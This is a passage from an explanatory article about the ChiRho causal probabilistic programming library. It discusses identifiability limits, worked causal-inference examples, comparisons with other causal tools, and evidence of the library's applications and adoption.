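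Luedtke tested whether those intervals contain the truth as often as they should, using 1,000 simulated datasets for each target and sample size. The intervals contained the truth 92% to 95% of the time with 1,000 or more observations, but only 79% to 91% of the time with 250. The hardest target to estimate was the average outcome if everyone received a treatment at three successive times. Even with 4,000 observations, the variance of that estimate was about twice the theoretical optimum.

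Dimple avoids the problem of the fixed standard deviation because it doesn't tie the data to a particular family of distributions. But it can only handle targets that can be built from its pieces, and its users must translate a causal question into a statistical one themselves. For the repeated treatment, that means writing out a chain of nested conditional means, which equals the causal quantity only under further assumptions. A ChiRho user has to supply a full model of how the data arise, but can then apply `do` to the model, and the program computes the consequences. Dimple therefore seems better for a standard effect in a large dataset, and ChiRho for a system whose mechanisms the user can describe. Luedtke warns that any automated method invites misuse by people who don't check its conditions, and suggests that future software could list those conditions for each analysis, which would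 also be useful in ChiRho.

Research on automation has continued, though much of it follows other approaches. One of these, automatic debiased machine learning, learns the correction from data by minimising a specially designed loss. It was first developed for targets that depend on regression functions, and *Automatic Debiased Machine Learning for Smooth Functionals of Nonparametric M-Estimands* (2025) extends it to a wider class of quantities defined by minimising a loss. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), a review of open problems in causal inference, still includes finding suitable losses for general targets, along with automatic higher-order corrections, which could reduce some of the error left by first-order methods. *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026) cites MC-EIF.

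### Other worked examples

The smallest example in the documentation is the readme's quick start. A hidden variable *h* raises both *x* and *y*, and *x* also raises *y*. Among cases where *x* happens to be 1, *y* averages 1.5, because a high *x* suggests a high *h*. Under do(*x* = 1), the average is 1.0. (Basis gives the wrong spread in the code's comments. The variance of *y* is 6 without the intervention and 2 with it, not 2 and 1.)

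The longer examples cover most of the standard problems in causal inference. The examples on backdoor adjustment and the DR learner apply when the data include all the confounders. The DR learner is a doubly robust method for estimating effects that differ between people, and Basis tests it with a deliberately misspecified model.

Several examples deal with unmeasured confounders. One uses an instrumental variable, which affects the outcome only through its influence on the treatment. Another uses a neural network, the causal effect variational autoencoder, to infer hidden confounders from measured proxies. A third assumes that members of the same group share their hidden confounders, as pupils at one school might. Synthetic difference-in-differences uses repeated measurements over time to estimate what would have happened to the treated units without treatment.

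The documentation's contents page also lists mediation analysis, which separates a treatment's direct effect from its effect through an intermediate variable, and an application that estimates how drugs change gene expression in single cells. All these examples use the same few operations and differ mainly in the model and its assumptions.

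## What the user must supply, how other tools compare, and who uses ChiRho

ChiRho's users supply the causal assumptions, and the library computes what follows from them. Basis warns in the readme that ChiRho "does not answer causal questions by magic", and cites Pearl's maxim that "behind any causal conclusion there must lie some causal assumption". Basis describes the library as "a substrate for writing causal assumptions as probabilistic programs".

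ChiRho is also part of a larger plan at Basis. *Our work* says the institute's main research medium will be "a digital lingua franca of artificial intelligence", meaning a growing body of open-source software, and gives ChiRho as one example. Neither text claims that ChiRho makes reasoning transparent. Gopinathan (2026), a research scientist at Basis, comes closer in *A Programming Languages Take on Principled Foundations for AI*. The paper calls powerful current techniques often "ad-hoc, opaque and hard to analyse" and offers probabilistic programming as one building block of a more principled approach, but it is describing a research programme rather than ChiRho itself.

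### The causal roadmap

The introductory tutorial ends with the causal roadmap, a procedure that Maya Petersen and Mark van der Laan published in 2014. Basis goes through its seven steps and explains how far ChiRho supports each one:

| Step | In ChiRho |
|---|---|
| 1. Describe the system with a causal model | Write a Pyro program |
| 2. Link the data to the model | Condition the program on the data, modelling missing data if necessary |
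| 3. Specify the causal quantity | Combine `do`, world-splitting and conditioning |
| 4. Assess identifiability | No automated support |
| 5. State the statistical problem | Not covered |
| 6. Estimate | Run Pyro's inference algorithms |
| 7. Interpret | No help with judging whether assumptions or conclusions are valid |

The fourth step matters most. A causal quantity is identifiable if the assumptions and unlimited data of the available kind would fix its value. In the tutorial's simulated dataset, the ATE of smoking on cancer is 0.50, and the data fix it because they include everyone's stress. Suppose instead that nobody had recorded stress. The data would then show only that 45% of people smoke, and that 70% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers get cancer. They would not show how many smokers would have got cancer anyway, or how many non-smokers would have got it if they had smoked. The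 two extremes are

- all non-smokers would have got cancer as smokers, and no smokers would have got it otherwise: (0.45 × 0.7 + 0.55) − 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.81
- no non-smokers would have got cancer as smokers, and all smokers would have got it anyway: 0.45 × 0.7 − (0.55 × 0.1 + 0.45) = −0.19

Without further assumptions, every effect between these two fits the data equally well, however many people the dataset includes. A user could still keep stress in the program as a hidden variable and run inference. ChiRho would return a posterior without any warning, and the priors would determine the posterior's shape within that range. An experienced user might notice that the posterior stops narrowing as the data grow. The variational method in the tutorial can hide this sign, because it often settles on one region of plausible values and understates the uncertainty.

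Basis writes in the tutorial that future versions will check identifiability. The check would use either Pearl's do-calculus, a set of rules for turning questions about interventions into questions about observable data, or a numerical approach such as the simulation-based test that Witty developed with David Jensen and Vikash Mansinghka. Version 0.3.0 seems to include neither, and none of the seven modules listed in its readme is for identifiability. Wang and colleagues, two of whom work at Basis, still write that users need to address identifiability separately.

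A check based only on the causal graph would also be too strict for some of ChiRho's uses. It tests whether an effect is identifiable whatever the mathematical form of each mechanism, but a ChiRho program usually specifies that form, and the extra assumptions can be enough to make the effect identifiable. Basis says it chose most of its examples partly because they have an "unconventional or limited identification result". A numerical test would be more useful for such models, but ChiRho lacks one, so users must do the hardest part of the analysis themselves.

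### Two causal directions

The tutorial's program that chooses between two causal directions has a related problem. Both of its models draw stress first, then smoking and cancer in opposite orders, with each variable depending on all the earlier ones. Each model has seven adjustable probabilities, which are enough to reproduce any joint distribution of the three yes-or-no variables exactly, because the probabilities of their eight possible combinations must sum to 1. More observational data therefore cannot help determine which direction is right.

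The result of fitting this program to the tutorial's dataset, in which smoking does cause cancer, is easy to work out. Give the two models equal prior probability and every conditional probability a uniform prior, as in the tutorial. As the dataset grows, the odds in favour of the true model approach

(0.16 × 0.84 × 0.58 × 0.42) / (0.30 × 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.40) ≈ 0.65

The numerator multiplies the shares of unstressed people with and without cancer (16% and 84%) by the same shares for stressed people (58% and 42%). The denominator does the same for smoking. Odds of 0.65 correspond to a probability of 39%, so the true model ends up less probable than the false one. The probability would be the same with ten million people as with ten thousand. It moves away from 50% because uniform priors on the probabilities in one program do not imply the same prior over joint distributions as uniform priors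 in the other. A user who began 90% sure that smoking causes cancer would end up 85% sure.

With 61% of the probability on an effect of zero, the posterior mean of the ATE would be about 0.20. Neither model has an effect of that size, so reporting only the mean would mislead readers.

Checking each model separately for identifiability would not reveal the problem, because each gives a definite answer once the user accepts its causal direction. The direction has to come from an experiment or from outside knowledge, such as the fact that most patients started smoking long before they fell ill. The mixture still improves on a single model because it represents the disagreement as uncertainty about the effect, provided the user thought of both possibilities.

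### Assumptions in code

Basis writes in the tutorial that ChiRho models encode causal assumptions "implicitly by how interventions transform them". The assumption that stress is the only confounder isn't written anywhere in the smoking program, so a reader has to infer it from the lack of any other common cause. The autonomy assumption and the independence of noise between worlds are just as easy to miss.

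But people can read the code, run it and change it. A critic who suspects that being forced to smoke is stressful can add that to the program and see how much the cancer rate among forced smokers rises. The critic couldn't do this with a published estimate that came without code. Code also records details that a causal diagram leaves out, including the size of each effect and how noise enters.

This works well for doubts that a reader already has, but running a program cannot reveal a confounder that nobody put in it. Causal diagrams share this weakness, since a missing arrow is also an unstated assumption. But they show all the variables and arrows at once, and software can use them to work out which variables should be independent in the data. Pyro gives ChiRho users some of this advantage by drawing diagrams of models, as it does in Basis' tutorial. The tutorial gives no evidence on whether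 readers find mistakes more often in a ChiRho program than in a diagram or a written list of assumptions.

### Tools that start from a graph

DoWhy, a Python library that began at Microsoft Research, divides the work into four stages. The user provides a causal graph, and DoWhy looks for a formula that identifies the effect, estimates the effect from data, and tries to refute the estimate. One refutation test replaces the treatment with a random placebo, which should reduce the estimated effect to about zero. Another simulates an unmeasured confounder to measure how much it would change the estimate.

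DoWhy therefore covers the fourth step of the roadmap and helps with the seventh, but passing its tests does not prove that the assumptions are true. If an analyst forgot about stress and estimated the effect of smoking at 0.60, the placebo test would not detect the error, because a random treatment has no association with cancer.

Y0, another Python package, specialises in identification. The user provides a graph and a causal question, and Y0 returns a formula in terms of the available data if one of its algorithms can find it. Hoyt, Bakker and colleagues say in *Causal identification with Y0* (2025) that Y0 has the most complete set of identification algorithms of any causal inference package. DoWhy and several others implement only the simplest of these algorithms.

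Their example is a graph in which smoking causes cancer both directly and through tar in the lungs. Y0 gives the effect as a sum over levels of tar, which simplifies to the cancer rate among smokers, as it should when there are no confounders. Hoyt and colleagues then add a hidden common cause of smoking and tar, such as a preference for tar-free cigarettes. The basic algorithm fails on this graph, but a more advanced one finds a formula that combines the observational data with a randomised trial of smoking's effect on tar, so Y0 can also show what further data would help.

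Y0 does not estimate the size of the effect, and Hoyt and colleagues call estimation from its more complicated formulas an open research question. They cite the automated corrections in ChiRho's robust module as recent progress. They also suggest that identification algorithms for hierarchical models, in which individuals belong to groups, would be useful for languages such as ChiRho. Y0 could determine whether a question has an answer and ChiRho could then estimate it, but users currently have to connect the two tools themselves.

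### Other causal languages

*Causal Probabilistic Programming via Magmadic Do-Notation* (Román, 2026) builds identification into a probabilistic language. The user supplies a table of data and a causal graph, which may include hidden common causes. `intervene` then runs an identification algorithm. If it succeeds, the language rewrites the question as an ordinary probabilistic program. Otherwise, the language reports an error. In the version of the smoking example without data on stress, the user would get an error instead of a posterior.

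One of Román's examples compares two treatments for a disease with an easier and a harder variant. Treatment A succeeds in 61 of 75 cases (81.3%) and treatment B in 88 of 105 (83.8%), but A does better on each variant separately:

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Easier variant (120 patients) | 28 of 30 | 78 of 90 |
| Harder variant (60 patients) | 33 of 45 | 10 of 15 |

Doctors gave A to most of the patients with the harder variant, which lowered its overall success rate. If each treatment were given to the full mix of patients, A would succeed in 87% of cases and B in 80%. A ChiRho user can get the same answer by writing a model with the variant as a confounder. Román's language needs only the graph and the table, not priors or a model of each mechanism. But it handles only distributions with finitely many outcomes, and its `intervene` can compute the effects of interventions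 but not counterfactuals about individuals.

The older languages are closer to ChiRho. *A Language for Counterfactual Generative Models* (Tavares et al., 2021) introduces OmegaC, which adds an operator like Pearl's do to a general-purpose probabilistic language. The paper's example of a counterfactual question is whether a drug that failed at one dose would have worked at twice that dose. A drawback, according to Wang and colleagues, is that OmegaC's intervention operator requires a non-standard way of evaluating programs. MultiVerse, a prototype from 2020, uses importance sampling, which generates many possible situations and weights each one by how well it fits the observed facts. ChiRho's main advantage over both is that it can use the models, inference algorithms and neural networks that Pyro and PyTorch already support.

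The drawback of that access is that ChiRho's causal mechanism is, as Wang and colleagues put it, "entangled with PyTorch vectorization and Pyro's custom effect handler system", though they also say the combination produces very fast code. Their paper comes partly from Basis, so this is also self-criticism. The entanglement affects how people write models. After an intervention, `smokes` holds one value for each world, so an ordinary Python `if smokes:` no longer works. The tutorial instead looks up cancer probabilities with an indexing function that can handle several worlds at once.

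Wang and colleagues' Haskell library keeps ChiRho's design but represents the worlds without tensors. It also includes the variables a user can intervene on in the model's type, which the compiler checks before the program runs. ChiRho's `do` matches variables by name during the run, so a misspelt name matches nothing. Wang and colleagues have translated the whole ChiRho tutorial into Haskell, which suggests that the causal ideas don't depend on Pyro. Like ChiRho, the Haskell version leaves identifiability to the user.

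### Applications

The clearest application of ChiRho is PyCIEMSS, a library for simulating systems such as epidemics. Users describe a model in a standard file format, and PyCIEMSS can simulate it, fit it to data, combine it with other models or search for the intervention that best meets a goal. According to CIEMSS, the project that develops it, PyCIEMSS runs on ChiRho, but users don't have to work with ChiRho directly.

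DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, provided the money through ASKEM, a programme for building and maintaining scientific models. DARPA (2022) announced on 23 September that it had selected Basis, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and the University of Texas at Austin as one of the teams building simulation tools. Basis created ChiRho's GitHub repository three days later. The programme was due to last 42 months. DARPA ASKEM's *Probabilistic and Causal Simulation Workflows* lists PyCIEMSS and ChiRho together under "Coming soon". Its suggested user is a modeller at a county health department who is not in a hurry, because probabilistic simulations take longer to run. This shows the software's intended use, but not that any health department used it. PyCIEMSS was not among the repositories visible on the CIEMSS GitHub page in November 2025, so it may have moved or become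 private.

Basis also uses ChiRho in its research on animal behaviour. Its package Collab estimates how strongly foraging animals value food, the company of other animals and information from them. According to Basis' *Collaborative Animal Behavior Modeling with Collab* (2023), the package supports both Pyro and ChiRho, and the parts on dynamical systems assume some knowledge of ChiRho.

The project's first paper, *Linking cognitive strategy, neural mechanism, and movement statistics in group foraging behaviors* (2024), by Urbaniak, Xie and Mackevicius, analyses birds in New York parks and reproduces an earlier finding that foraging locusts respond to what other locusts are doing. The team's summary doesn't mention ChiRho, nor does Fetty (2024) in *Artificial Intelligence and Animal Group Behavior*, although Fetty notes Urbaniak's expertise in causal probabilistic programming. The study may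 not have needed ChiRho, since according to Collab's documentation, its ordinary foraging analyses require knowledge of Pyro.

The evidence that ChiRho is used in city planning is even weaker. *Citymaking through participatory modeling*, from Basis, proposes a model that would let New York residents and officials explore the effects of rezoning or of different budgets. Some of its sample questions are counterfactual, such as how a different policy in the past would have affected a community group. ChiRho would suit these questions, but Basis mentions only its "core technology", without naming ChiRho, and describes a plan rather than a finished application.

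### Outside use and maintenance

Independent use is harder to find. Román and Hoyt and colleagues both cite ChiRho, which shows interest but not adoption. Román wrote a separate implementation in another programming language. Hoyt and colleagues cite ChiRho as a possible partner for Y0, but they aren't complete outsiders. Jeremy Zucker, one of the two lead authors, belonged to the reading group that Witty credits with early discussions of these ideas, and he works at the laboratory that joined Basis in the DARPA programme.

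ChiRho has a small following on GitHub, where users can star a project to bookmark it or show support. Its repository had 203 stars and 12 forks (copies made by other users) on 1 May 2025, and 270 stars and 19 forks by June 2026. DoWhy, which is older and serves a broader audience, already had more than 7,000 stars in 2025, though stars measure attention rather than use.

ChiRho remains Basis' most popular repository, though some of the institute's newer work overlaps with it. The library effectful, with 43 stars in June 2026, provides effect handlers for general programming, independent of Pyro. That could help with the entanglement that Wang and colleagues describe, and it fits Witty's understanding that Basis planned to rebuild the foundations of probabilistic programming. Another library, dynestyx, with 28 stars, adds support for dynamical systems to NumPyro, a version of Pyro that runs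 on the numerical library JAX instead of PyTorch. It covers some of the same ground as ChiRho's dynamical module. As of July 2026, ChiRho had no release after 0.3.0, and Basis seems to be putting more effort into these newer libraries than into ChiRho.
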